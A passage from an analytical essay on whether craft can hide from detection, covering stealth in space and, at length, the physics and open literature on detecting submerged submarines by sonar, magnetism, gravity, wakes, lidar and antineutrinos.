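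Distance from the Sun also helps. The black ball absorbs about 40 watts at Jupiter's distance and about 1.2 watts at Neptune's, where it would settle at about 51 K and emit practically nothing in NEO Surveyor's main band. But on the path that uses the least fuel, the ball would take almost three years to reach Earth from Jupiter's orbit and about 30 years from Neptune's.

A hider could also use an asteroid as cover. One a kilometre across near the Earth absorbs about a gigawatt of sunlight and re-emits it as heat. A one-megawatt machine inside would add only 0.1 percent, so a seeker measuring total brightness would need to know the asteroid's normal output that precisely to notice it. The machine's heat would have to spread out before reaching the surface, or a nearby probe could find a warm patch. Rock conducts heat poorly, so at this power the hider would probably need pipes running through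 much of the asteroid. The asteroid's path is also predictable, and a seeker with enough weapons could attack every suspicious asteroid.

Reaching the hiding place is the hardest part, because the launch or engine burn can reveal the object's path. Afterwards, a puff of cold gas that changes the object's speed by one metre per second would move it tens of thousands of kilometres off that path in a year. That is enough to make an old aiming point useless, but a telescope a few million kilometres away could still cover the whole region in one view. The hider therefore has to release the object unobserved, or among so many others that the seeker cannot track them all.

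### Radar, reflected sunlight and stealth satellites

A cold hull does not hide a ship from radar. ToughSF estimates that a 100-megawatt radar with a 20-metre dish would detect its second ship at 4,000 to 5,800 kilometres, even if the hull absorbed 99.99 percent of the radio waves. But because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, extending the range from 4,000 to a million kilometres would require a radar about four billion times as sensitive. Radar is therefore much better for guarding a planet than for searching the Solar System.

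Radar range varies with the fourth root of a target's radar signature, which also limits how much a hider gains from reducing its echo. Microwave Journal's *Chinese researchers look at how to keep satellites under the radar* describes a satellite, proposed by the engineer Kang Guohua in a 2017 patent, that would stay folded into a smooth shape like an American football most of the time and extend its solar panels only when needed. Kang calculated that this would reduce the radar signature by a factor of more than 300, which shortens a radar's range by a factor of about four.

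Another patent, *Satellite signature suppression shield* (Eldridge, McKechnie and Hefley, 1994), covers an inflatable mirrored cone that a satellite points at the ground. The cone reflects light and radar pulses out into space and blocks the view of the warm satellite behind it. The inventors claim that it would make the satellite 10 to 100 times fainter to radar and infrared sensors and 1,000 times fainter in visible light. It must point toward the threat, so it would not hide the satellite from a sensor off to the side. It may also interfere with the satellite's own work, so the inventors suggest turning it into place for only 10 to 15 minutes at a time.

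The United States built stealth satellites, although most details remain secret. The National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004) reprints an account by its senior fellow Jeffrey Richelson of a photographic satellite code-named Misty. The space shuttle *Atlantis* released it in March 1990. CIA analysts had judged that Soviet radars and cameras were unlikely to track it, but secrecy kept the programme from consulting the Naval Research Laboratory, which had more experience in tracking satellites.

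Four amateur observers, Russell Eberst, Daniel Karcher, Pierre Neirinck and Ted Molczan, found Misty anyway. They worked out that it was about 800 kilometres up, in an orbit that no other American military satellite used. They followed a series of its manoeuvres, including an apparent explosion that may have been a deception or just discarded debris, and lost it around November 1990. Microwave Journal attributes the sightings to shiny shields that were bright in sunlight. Supercluster cautions that accounts of the design are mostly speculation, and no public evidence shows that Misty used the patented cone.

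Another satellite may have been better hidden. In July 1998 the amateurs Ed Cannon and Mike McCants discovered an unidentified object near geostationary orbit. SatTrackCam (2011) reports that later analysis by Molczan strengthened the case that it was Prowler, a rumoured stealth satellite from a 1990 shuttle flight. Cannon and McCants probably found it only after its working life had ended. If the identification is right, amateur observers missed a working satellite for years, though governments with better sensors may have known about it.

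### How much of the absolute claim survives

The saying "There ain't no stealth in space" is largely true for a craft that runs a megawatt of machinery for months within view of a large telescope network. Such a craft can hide from telescopes in known places, or hide until its coolant runs out, but none of these methods hides it from every direction indefinitely.

The claim is wrong about small, dormant objects unless the seeker can afford an enormous network of telescopes. If the one-metre black ball could be anywhere within 1.5 AU of the Sun and a quarter of an AU above or below the plane of the planets, the seeker would need at least 31,000 ideal telescopes to have one within range of every point. At $100 million each, they would cost about $3 trillion.

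Even that would not be enough, because each telescope takes 160 days to search its whole sky, and a ball drifting past at 10 kilometres a second would leave its range within about 10 days. Searching quickly enough would take about 15 times as many telescopes. Much cheaper telescopes would help the seeker, though smaller balls could offset that. The hider's advantage lasts only while the ball stays dormant. If the ball fires a powerful engine to attack, even a modest network could detect it from across the inner Solar System.

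## How a submerged submarine can be sensed

Seawater blocks most of the signals that make a working spacecraft easy to find. It absorbs heat radiation within a fraction of a millimetre and radar within far less than a metre. Even blue-green light, which penetrates best, is almost gone after a few hundred metres.

The sea also carries heat away. Stefanick puts a missile submarine at about 170 metres long and 13 metres in diameter. At 5 knots (9 kilometres an hour), it passes through about 350 tonnes of water every second. If it released 20 megawatts of heat into that water, the water would warm by only about 0.014 °C and then mix with the colder water around it. An infrared satellite measures only the sea surface, so it could detect this heat only if the warmed water rose that far.

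Sound is the one signal that travels a long way through seawater, but waves, rain, ships and animals fill the sea with noise. A submarine also produces weaker signals, including a magnetic field, a wake and particles from its reactor. Each fades differently with distance and must be distinguished from a different kind of background noise.

### The passive sonar equation

A passive sonar only listens. Engineers predict what it can detect with an equation in decibels, which DOSITS's *Sonar Equation Example*, from an educational website about underwater sound, gives as

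SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

- SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at the sonar's output.
- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the submarine at a distance of one metre.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- NL, the noise level, is the loudness of the sea around the sonar.
- AG, the array gain, is how much noise the sonar rejects by combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones) so that it listens in one direction. In ideal conditions, 100 hydrophones give about 20 dB.

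The sonar detects the submarine when the SNR exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many misses and false alarms the operators accept.

Suppose, for illustration, that the source level is 120 dB, the noise level 65 dB, the array gain 20 dB and the threshold 5 dB. The sound can then lose up to 120 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 70 dB on the way and still be detected. If it spreads equally in all directions, the loss is 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres. The loss reaches 70 dB at about 3,200 metres, which is the detection range.

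Sound can no longer spread freely up and down once it reaches the surface and the seabed. If it spread only sideways after the first kilometre, the same submarine would be detectable at 10 kilometres. Layers of water at different temperatures and pressures can also bend sound into channels that carry it much farther. In an example from DOSITS, a receiver near Hawaii picks up a powerful low-frequency source off California, 3,000 kilometres away.

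### What quieting achieves

If the submarine in the example were 20 dB quieter, its sound could lose only 50 dB on the way to the sonar and still be detected, so the detection range would fall from 3,200 metres to about 320. Each sonar would then cover a hundredth of the area. To recover the lost range through array gain alone, the seeker would need about 10,000 hydrophones instead of 100. Even that might not work, because the sea distorts sound differently along different paths, and the signals reaching hydrophones far apart may not match well enough to combine.

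Reductions of this size are possible. Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* cites specialists who said that cutting the error in gear-tooth size from 0.1 to 0.01 millimetres lowered a submarine's source level by 30 to 40 dB. If the sound spreads spherically, that shortens the detection range by a factor of 32 to 100. Miasnikov adds that Russian missile submarines were harder to silence than American ones because they had two reactors and two propeller shafts, which made them more reliable.

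*Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?* (Miasnikov, 1994) estimated the greatest distances at which American attack submarines could hear Russian missile submarines. According to the abstract on armscontrol.ru, the Americans could not plausibly trail the Russian boats in secret day after day, provided that Russia used advanced silencing and maintained the boats properly. That condition mattered in the 1990s, when the Russian navy was short of money.

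Two quiet missile submarines, the British HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick takes such accidents as evidence of how hard modern submarines are to hear. Further quieting eventually stops being useful. In the example, another 20 dB of quieting would reduce the detection range from 320 metres to 32, less than the length of the submarine.

### How much the sea itself changes the range

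Speed and location can matter as much as engineering. The Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, which Stefanick cites, modelled two kinds of American sonar: a long array on the seabed and a shorter one towed behind a ship.

| Sonar | Type of sound | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed array | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
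| Seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

Broadband sound is a hiss across many frequencies, such as the noise of water flowing past the hull. Narrowband sound consists of steady tones from rotating machinery. A tone is easier to detect because the sonar can filter out every other frequency. If background noise is spread evenly across a band 1,000 hertz wide, a one-hertz filter centered on the tone removes 99.9 percent of the noise, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 30 dB.

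The ranges within single cells of the table are wide because ocean conditions vary so much. Noise in the deep central part of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 (20 dB) between winter and summer, so the submarine in the worked example could be detectable at 3 kilometres in one season and at 300 metres in the other. On the continental slope east of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. Shipping has recently been raising the noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, by about 10 dB a decade.

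A seeker can predict such effects only by surveying the seabed and the water above it. Colmer and Ellem, in *Remote Undersea Surveillance*, report that by 2015 Australia had mapped only about a quarter of the seabed in its own waters with modern sonar, and that it knew even less about many other properties that affect detection. A country can fill these gaps more easily near its own coast than in waters an enemy patrols.

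### What machine learning can recover from noise

A sonar can detect a sound that is weaker than the noise if it averages for long enough. O'Reilly's *Sonar System Example Calculations*, from a textbook on underwater acoustics, includes an exercise on whether 11 hydrophones can detect a 110 dB source 2 kilometres away in 65 dB of noise. The sonar must detect the source 70 percent of the time, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. After the array rejects what noise it can, the signal has about 9 percent of the power of the remaining noise. Averaging about 1,100 independent measurements would be enough, and collecting them takes roughly a second in a band 1,000 hertz wide.

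That calculation depends on knowing the average noise level. An error of 1 dB in that level is a 26 percent error in power, nearly three times the strength of the signal, and listening for longer does not reduce the error.

Machine learning can reduce this error by estimating the noise more accurately from weather and traffic. It can also recognise the combination of tones that a type of machinery makes, but it cannot recover a signal whose effect on the data is too small to tell apart from chance.

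Stefanick reports that trained classifiers outperform conventional ones at particular tasks when they have enough data, but found no comprehensive analysis of how well they perform when noise and transmission change. The best training data comes from a fixed sensor in home waters, where operators can record the background continuously and often know which vessels were nearby.

### Active and multistatic sonar

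A seeker who cannot hear a submarine can send out a pulse of sound and listen for the echo. The pulse has to travel both ways, so the transmission loss counts twice. DOSITS gives the equation as

SNR = SL − 2TL + TS − (NL − AG)

SL is now the loudness of the sonar's own pulse, and TS, the target strength, measures how much of the pulse the submarine reflects. DOSITS describes a hypothetical submarine-hunting sonar that transmits at 8,000 hertz with a source level of 220 dB and an array gain of 20 dB. If the target strength is 15 dB and the noise and threshold are the same as in the passive example, the sound can lose 92.5 dB each way and still be detected. Seawater absorbs about 0.8 dB per kilometre at this frequency, so the range is about 13 kilometres.

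Quieter machinery does not weaken this echo. A rubbery coating that absorbs 90 percent of the echo, or 10 dB, would still leave a range of just under 10 kilometres, whereas 10 dB of quieting would cut the passive range by more than two-thirds. Active sonar has therefore become more important as submarines have become quieter. With the same figures, however, a single hydrophone on the submarine could pick up the sonar pulse from about 67 kilometres away.

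Real ranges can be much shorter because the seabed and the surface also send back echoes. A louder pulse does not help against these echoes, since it makes them louder too. Stefanick cites measurements in the shallow Yellow Sea, where an active sonar at 10,000 hertz typically had a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth.

*Multistatic* sonar uses one or more transmitters with receivers in other places. The receivers stay silent, so the submarine's crew can learn where the transmitter is but not where the receivers are. The time between the direct pulse and the echo puts the submarine on an ellipse, with the transmitter at one focus and the receiver at the other. Ellipses from several receivers cross at the submarine's position.

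If absorption is negligible, as it can be at much lower frequencies, the strength of the echo depends on the distance from transmitter to submarine multiplied by the distance from submarine to receiver. With the figures above, a sonar with its transmitter and receiver together would reach 42 kilometres. If they were separate, a receiver 10 kilometres from the submarine could work with a transmitter 178 kilometres away. A navy could therefore use a few powerful transmitters and many cheap receivers.

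Stefanick expects such networks, perhaps combined with magnetic sensors, to be the most cost-effective way to detect submarines over the next 20 years. They suit defenders best, because a navy in its own waters does not mind if an intruder hears the transmitters.

### Magnetism

A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. At distances beyond about three times its length, the hull acts like a small bar magnet, whose field falls as the cube of distance.

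Some advocates of quantum magnetometers claim a detection range of 6 kilometres, compared with Stefanick's figure of about one. The submarine's field would be 6³, or 216, times weaker at 6 kilometres than at one. Sensors sensitive enough for a field that weak already exist. *Quantifying the Advantage of Vector over Scalar Magnetic Sensor Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that optically pumped magnetometers, which use light to measure how atoms respond to the field, reach tens of femtotesla, several hundred times better than the fluxgates common on spacecraft.

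The larger obstacle is background magnetic noise, which Li and colleagues say is typically hundreds of picotesla in marine environments, thousands of times the noise of the best sensors. Some of it comes from solar activity, and some from seawater, which conducts electricity and so creates magnetic fields as it moves through the Earth's field. Subtracting one sensor's reading from that of another beside it can cancel the noise they share, but it also cancels most of a distant submarine's field, which is nearly the same at both. The remaining difference falls as the fourth power of distance, so it is about 1,300 times weaker at 6 kilometres than at 1 kilometre.

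The 6-kilometre claim therefore needs a demonstration at sea, not just a sensitive laboratory instrument. Krelina (2021), in *Quantum Technology for Military Applications*, also warns against exaggerated expectations of such devices.

More modest gains are plausible. *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* (Lisman, 2019) describes a laser-pumped helium magnetometer that its maker expected to be 20 to 30 times more sensitive than the fluxgates on American patrol aircraft. Because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, that would multiply the detection range by about three at most.

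The hider can use coils to cancel the hull's magnetism. Lisman reports that these can mask 99 percent of it, which would cut the detection range by a factor of 4.6, but the study Lisman cites tested a model ship in a laboratory. A builder can also make the hull from a metal that is hardly magnetic, as the Soviet Union did when it used titanium for its Alpha-class attack submarines.

Sensors on the seabed avoid the noise of a moving aircraft and can watch one place continuously. Li and colleagues simulated networks of them at a depth of 24 metres, about the average for Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne. The simulated target circled on the surface at about 11 knots. Spacing the sensors 200, 300 or 400 metres apart required 288, 132 or 72 of them, respectively. The simulated noise ranged from 32 to 320 picotesla.

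The simulation compared scalar sensors, which measure only the magnetic field's strength, with vector sensors, which also measure its direction. Vector sensors did better by more than a factor of three, and a sparse network of them could outperform a denser scalar one. If the tracker knows the target's magnetism, one vector sensor is usually enough to locate the target, while a scalar network needs at least three sensors.

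The largest of these networks covered only about 12 square kilometres. The simulated target was weakly magnetic, and its field would fall below even the lowest noise level at about 120 to 160 metres. A submarine would be more magnetic, but a target a thousand times as magnetic would be detectable only ten times as far away. Li and colleagues also assumed that the noise at each sensor was independent, whereas waves and solar activity create noise that neighbouring sensors share. A tracker might do better than the simulation if it can subtract this shared noise, but would do worse if it mistakes the noise for a target. Such networks look practical for detecting submarines that cross shallow channels, but not for covering an ocean.

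### Electric fields and gravity

Different metals in seawater form a weak battery. Current flows between a steel hull and a bronze propeller, for example, and creates an electric field in the water. According to studies that Stefanick cites, this field stands out from natural noise out to tens of metres. That range is enough to trigger a mine but too short for a search.

Gravity seems more promising at first, because no material blocks it. *New detection tech could make AUKUS submarines obsolete*, an article on the Australian commentary site Pearls and Irritations, describes Chinese research on a superconducting sensor. It argues that a submarine cannot hide its gravitational effects because it cannot switch off its mass.

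A submerged submarine is hard to detect by its gravity because it weighs the same as the water it displaces, so its gravitational pull is nearly the same as that water's would be. A small difference remains because builders put the heavy parts low in the hull to keep it stable. Hackaday's *Hunting Submarines Via Gravity Is A Tough Errand* (2026) summarises a 1989 study for the US Navy, which calculated that the best instruments of the time might detect this difference from about 30 metres away. Even if the submarine were a heavy object in empty space, the range would be only about 100 metres.

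The leftover field weakens with the cube of distance, as a magnet's does. For an 18,000-tonne submarine whose centre of mass lies 30 centimetres below its centre of buoyancy, the pull at one kilometre would be at most about 7 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's gravity. An instrument would have to be about 37,000 times as sensitive to extend the range from 30 metres to one kilometre, which agrees with Hackaday's figure of four to five orders of magnitude.

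Such a gravity sensor would also pick up the seabed. Stefanick points out that the seeker would have to distinguish a submarine from features such as sand waves, which can be more than 15 metres high in the Taiwan Strait. Magnetic sensors already have a longer range, so gravity sensing would add little to the seeker's capability.

### Wakes that reach the surface

A moving submarine pushes water aside and raises a low mound on the surface above it, called the *Bernoulli hump*. Lisman gives its height as 1.6 centimetres for an American Ohio-class missile submarine travelling at 10 metres per second (about 20 knots) at a depth of 100 metres. The height grows roughly with the square of speed. At 2.5 metres per second, closer to a quiet patrol speed, the hump would be about a millimetre high, while ordinary waves are often a thousand times higher.

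The submarine also makes a V-shaped wake like a ship's, but the waves at the surface weaken quickly as the submarine goes deeper. Their height is roughly proportional to exp(−gd/U²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the submarine's depth and U is its speed. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, this factor is about 1 in 18,000. At the same depth and 2.5 metres per second, it is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so there is practically no wake.

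Turbulence behind the submarine can have a more lasting effect. Seawater lies in layers of different density, and a disturbance can send *internal waves* along the boundaries between them. These waves can reach the surface some distance behind the submarine and change the pattern of ripples there. A synthetic aperture radar can record these patterns through cloud and at night. It combines the echoes that a satellite receives along its path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. In 1978 NASA's Seasat satellite showed that these images could reveal underwater terrain and wave patterns, and both the United States and the Soviet Union worked hard to find submarines this way.

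The published results are discouraging for the seeker. Stefanick cites a 2017 simulation by the Chinese researchers Liu and Jin, in which the radar image could reveal a submarine's wake under suitable conditions. The chance of detection dropped sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, the wind was strong, or the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. That ratio matters because the radar locates an object partly from how the echo changes as the satellite passes, so the sea's own motion blurs the image. If the satellite is 800 kilometres away, water moving towards it at one metre per second appears about 100 metres from its true position.

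Governments may know more than they publish. According to Lisman, the Pentagon blocked the release of precise commercial space radar after Seasat. But Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably detect deep, slow missile submarines without many false alarms. Radar might work better against an attack submarine moving fast in shallow water, as it would have to when hunting Chinese missile submarines in the Yellow Sea. China could then use radar drones to help protect its missile submarines.

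### Laser light and glowing plankton

A lidar sends laser pulses into the water and times the reflections. A submarine may show up as an early reflection or as a dark gap where its hull absorbs the light. Lisman puts the current depth limit at about 200 metres and mentions projections of 500 metres, based on China's Guanlan project, a planned satellite for studying the ocean.

Absorption makes a submarine at 500 metres far harder to detect with a laser than one at 200 metres. In clear ocean water, blue-green light weakens by a factor of about 2.7 every 25 metres or so. The light must travel an extra 600 metres down and back, which weakens it by a further factor of about 26 billion. Even in exceptionally clear water, where the same 2.7-fold weakening might take 50 metres, the further factor would be about 160,000. Each extra metre of depth therefore helps the submarine much more than a stronger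 laser helps the seeker.

The laser would also have to fire about 2,000 times a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses, because the satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second. Stefanick cites a model in which a satellite needs about one joule per pulse to detect light scattered back from the ocean, while five joules approaches the limit for eye safety. At one joule per pulse, that firing rate takes two kilowatts of laser light. A beam that covered a strip 10 metres wide would need about 500 days over the target area to scan 3 million square kilometres once.

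Cloud would interrupt even a much larger system. Clouds cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the time, and a submarine can move a long way before the sky clears. An aircraft can fly below some clouds, but it searches less area.

Many marine organisms glow when turbulence disturbs them, and this light can reveal a submarine. In 1918 it gave away the German submarine *U-34* in the Strait of Gibraltar, and Allied forces destroyed it. American and Soviet scientists later studied the effect. The light fades quickly in water, so it is mainly a danger to submarines near the surface. It is also visible only in the dark, and it appears around whales and schools of fish too.

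### Antineutrinos from the reactor

A nuclear reactor emits antineutrinos, which interact with matter so rarely that no shield can stop them. The crew can reduce their number only by running the reactor at lower power, and even a reactor that has just shut down emits some. But the particles also pass through almost any detector, so the seeker needs thousands of tonnes of liquid to detect a few. Their intensity also falls with the square of the distance from the reactor.

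*Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) estimates what a detector with 20,000 tonnes of liquid could do in the Strait of Gibraltar. When an antineutrino strikes a proton in the liquid, it produces a flash of light, followed by a second about a ten-thousandth of a second later. The pair helps distinguish antineutrinos from natural radioactivity. Cosmic rays cause most of the remaining false signals, so the detector has to lie deep, preferably at 300 metres or more.

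In Hallsjö's example, a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passes about 3 kilometres from the detector at 18 knots. Over six hours, the detector records an average of 1.6 antineutrinos from the submarine and 0.1 false signals. If two signals count as a detection, it detects 51 percent of submarines and has a 0.55 percent chance of a false alarm. With four such six-hour tests a day, a false alarm would occur about every 45 days.

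A slower submarine is harder to detect if, as Hallsjö assumes, reactor power rises with the cube of speed. The chance of detection at 5 knots would then be only about 2 percent. But this formula puts the reactor's output below 2 megawatts at that speed, and it ignores the power that the crew and equipment use. If the reactor never ran below 10 megawatts, the chance would be about one in five, because a slow submarine spends longer near the detector.

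Detwiler, Gratta and colleagues were more pessimistic in an earlier paper, *Nuclear Propelled Vessels and Neutrino Oscillation Experiments* (2002), remarking in passing that reliable detection was impossible with "any conceivable detector size". They were considering submarines 40 or 50 kilometres from existing laboratories. Scaled to 3 kilometres, their expected count is close to Hallsjö's, so the two papers agree on the physics but differ over how near the submarine must come.

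A mobile detector would not extend the range much. In an informal conference talk, *SNIFR*, Goldsack (2023) imagined a cargo ship carrying 300,000 tonnes of detector liquid and estimated that it could detect a 50-megawatt reactor from about 2 kilometres away. The ship would need to stay within range for hours, and its detector could not show which direction the antineutrinos came from.

Fixed detectors could monitor a narrow strait, and Hallsjö calculates that a line of three would make detection at Gibraltar much more reliable. It would take about 133 detectors across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to match the performance of one at Gibraltar. Those 133 would hold about 2.7 million tonnes of liquid in total. A submarine already in the open ocean would be out of their range.

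## Whether the oceans will become transparent

No one has publicly shown that any single type of sensor can find quiet submarines across an open ocean. Some analysts expect a combination of sensors to manage it. They predict a *transparent ocean*, one that a seeker senses densely enough to find submerged submarines and follow them. Their argument has four premises:

- Sensors are improving and becoming more numerous.
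- Networks can link them over large areas.
- AI can combine their data to reveal what no single sensor would.
- Submarine builders have little left to gain from quieting.

### How well the premises hold

The growth in numbers is the easiest to document. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, counts 159 Chinese research projects on undersea vehicles in 2019. By autumn 2025 China was testing two designs of uncrewed submarine, each about 40 metres long, with a reported range of 18,500 kilometres. The drone in the Chinese design study that Stefanick cites could follow a slow submarine for about 12 days. At the same speed, one of the new vehicles could keep going for about 12 weeks if it could cover its whole range quietly, which no published test shows. But no navy is likely to build tens of thousands of vehicles that large.

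Networking the sensors is harder, because sound carries data slowly under water and radio works only above the surface, so a distant sensor needs a cable or a buoy to report quickly. China's planned "Transparent Ocean" system has five layers: listening arrays connected by cables on the seabed, buoys that relay data, ships and aircraft that search from above, satellites that observe the surface, and AI software that combines the results. Much of the system is still being researched or prototyped. Horowitz sees it as a clear long-term threat to American undersea superiority, but thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating under water is so difficult.

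In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024), Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that submarine hunters have good sensors but lack a way to sort through more data, and messier data, than people can handle. If a submarine raises the readings of 100 sensors by half a standard deviation each, no single sensor can reliably detect it, but the average of all 100 rises by five of its own standard deviations. This works only if the noise at each sensor is independent and the signal reaches all 100. A network with one sensor every 20 kilometres cannot do this with a signal that fades within two kilometres.

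The premise that submarines can't get much quieter is probably true, but it helps the seeker less than it seems to, because a boat that is nearly as quiet as the background noise has little need to improve. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), an article on submarine hunting in a warming ocean, reports general agreement that engineers have already used most of the main ways to reduce noise. According to the article, passive sonar has equally little room to improve at long range, because the quietest boats are already so quiet and the sea is getting louder.

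### The Australian study

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues assign probabilities to the argument in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020). They call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect a submarine in it, a weaker condition than being able to follow one or locate a whole fleet.

At a two-day workshop in May 2019, the group chose ten issues it expected to affect whether the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s. They included batteries, underwater communication and *counter-detection*, the methods a submarine uses to avoid being found. Each issue had two possible outcomes, roughly success and failure, and the group started with even odds on each issue and on the main question.

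The group then judged how likely success on one issue would make success on another. For example, they gave drones a 75 percent chance of being able to form a dense sensing network if underwater communication became good enough. In general, they gave 90 percent to fields that had advanced rapidly in recent decades and 75 percent to those that had advanced steadily. They also drew 29 opinions from 16 publications, weighting each by the publication's reliability. A program called Intelfuze combined these numbers using *subjective logic*, a form of probabilistic reasoning that also tracks how uncertain each probability is.

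| Scenario | Chance that the oceans become transparent | Certainty of that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% | 79% |
| Seeker has no geographic advantage | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in counter-detection | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

These results rest entirely on judgement. The model does not include detection range, number of sensors or cost, so it would produce the same result whether a sensor could detect a submarine at one kilometre or at ten, although a seeker would need a hundred times as many sensors at the shorter range.

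Of the 26 opinions on issues that help a seeker, 23 put the chance of success at 90 percent. Four of those 23 supported the claim that new kinds of sensor will detect the next generation of quiet submarines. Two came from think-tank reports on undersea warfare, one from a shark study that used traces of DNA in seawater, and one from a report on detecting traces of hydrocarbons. The DNA and hydrocarbon research may show that chemical sensing is improving, but it doesn't show that a submarine leaves a trail that anyone could follow.

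Eight of the 29 opinions came from a single 2015 report by Bryan Clark, a former submariner. According to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015), Clark expected submarines to become much easier to detect, but he predicted that the main result would be radically new tactics.

Bradbury and colleagues conclude that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable", because progress in counter-detection lowered the chance of transparency only from 88 to 80 percent. The effect is small largely because they assumed that the oceans would still have a 25 percent chance of becoming transparent even if submarines succeed in avoiding detection. By their definition of transparency, that chance should be close to zero.

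Each link also covers only one technology, while a working network needs all of them together. If sensors, drones, communication and the ability to integrate them each have an 80 percent chance of being good enough, and those chances are independent, there is only a 41 percent chance that all four will be. The true figure could be higher, since progress in one field often helps another.

Bradbury and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They preferred words to numbers to avoid suggesting false precision, and they did not attempt a full review of the literature. Their 80 percent figure is useful evidence of what one group of specialists expected in 2019, but it cannot settle whether they were right. According to the study's foreword, the naval historian Norman Friedman, writing for the same university project, had concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

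### An early date and a 5 percent chance of escape

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, expects transparency much sooner, writing in 2025 that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. He points to the *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed American vessel that has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human intervention. This is good evidence that machines can follow a submarine, but it doesn't show that they can find one in an ocean.

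Stupples also suggests that quantum magnetometers could, in theory, detect a steel hull from tens of kilometres away. A submarine's magnetic field is 8,000 times weaker at 20 kilometres than at one kilometre, so the sea's magnetic noise is an even greater obstacle there than at the claimed range of 6 kilometres.

Stupples's suggestion about seabed cables is more promising. *Distributed acoustic sensing* sends light through an ordinary fibre-optic cable and measures how passing sound strains the glass, which turns the cable into a long microphone. The cables already exist, but each one covers only a strip of ocean. If a 10,000-kilometre cable could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away on either side, which would be impressive against a quiet boat, it would cover 200,000 square kilometres, or 2 percent of a 10-million-square-kilometre patrol area. Stupples calls the overall vision technically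 ambitious because layers of temperature and salt and the shape of the seabed distort signals.

A Chinese simulation study published in August 2025 produced a more dramatic figure, giving a submarine only a 5 percent chance of escaping a hunt directed by an AI system. The system used data from underwater sensors, radar, sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, and measurements of water temperature and salinity. Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute led the study, which Stephen Chen describes in *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*.

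Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), question how far this result applies. The simulation assumed several layers of linked active and passive sensors and, presumably, detailed data on the target's signature. There is no evidence that China has developed and tested all the necessary sensors, processors and communication links. Black and Kaushal therefore see the simulation as support for the idea of a layered defence, which they expect to work mainly in narrow passages and in waters that China already controls. Helicopters need nearby ships or bases and safe airspace, which makes the 5 percent figure even less relevant to a submarine in the mid-Pacific.

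### Why Sanchez and Stefanick expect submarines to stay hidden

In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez bases his confidence in missile submarines on rough calculations of what each technology could add. He finds that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors would not help much because they do not address what limits detection today. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real improvement, and the published results suggest it would be gradual.

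The objection that a sensor does not address the real limit would still hold at technological maturity. But an advance that looks implausible now might happen by then, so the case against satellites and lasers must rest on physical limits, such as how quickly seawater absorbs light.

Even gradual gains could matter. *Climate Change and Military Power* notes that losing a few decibels of signal can halve a sonar's range in some conditions. AI that recovered a few decibels could therefore double the range, and the seeker would need only a quarter as many sensors to cover the same area. Sanchez also relied on unclassified research, and navies may have better algorithms than the published ones.

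Stefanick accepts that sensors will improve, but argues that they will protect missile submarines before they threaten them. During the Cold War, American attack submarines could avoid a long search by waiting outside Soviet ports. New sensors near a port would help the defender detect and harass a waiting submarine. A submarine following another by passive sonar must also be quieter and faster than its target. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to have the acoustic advantage over Russia or China that it had over the Soviet Union.

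Russia and China are both building such defences. Russia has developed a seabed sonar system called Harmony, and in 2016 it deployed another fixed sonar with sensors up to 160 kilometres from the coast. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Coastal air defences keep enemy patrol aircraft away from the same waters. But the ships, aircraft and attack submarines guarding these waters cannot be used elsewhere.

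Defended waters are safe only as long as the hider controls them. If a stronger enemy jammed the sensors and drove off the patrols, the missile submarines would have less room to hide than in the open ocean. Sensor cables are also easy to damage. According to a news report that Stefanick cites, the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network were mysteriously cut in 2021. A seeker's cables far from home would be even harder to guard and repair.

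### What a warming sea does to sonar

These forecasts mostly treat the sea as constant. *Climate Change and Military Power* uses a climate model and a program that traces sound paths to compare conditions in six deep-water areas between 1970–1999 and 2070–2099. The table gives examples of the greatest distance at which the same passive sonar could detect the same submarine.

| Area | Submarine depth | 1970–1999 | 2070–2099 |
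|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | About 10 km | Almost 100 km |
| Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | Under 20 km |
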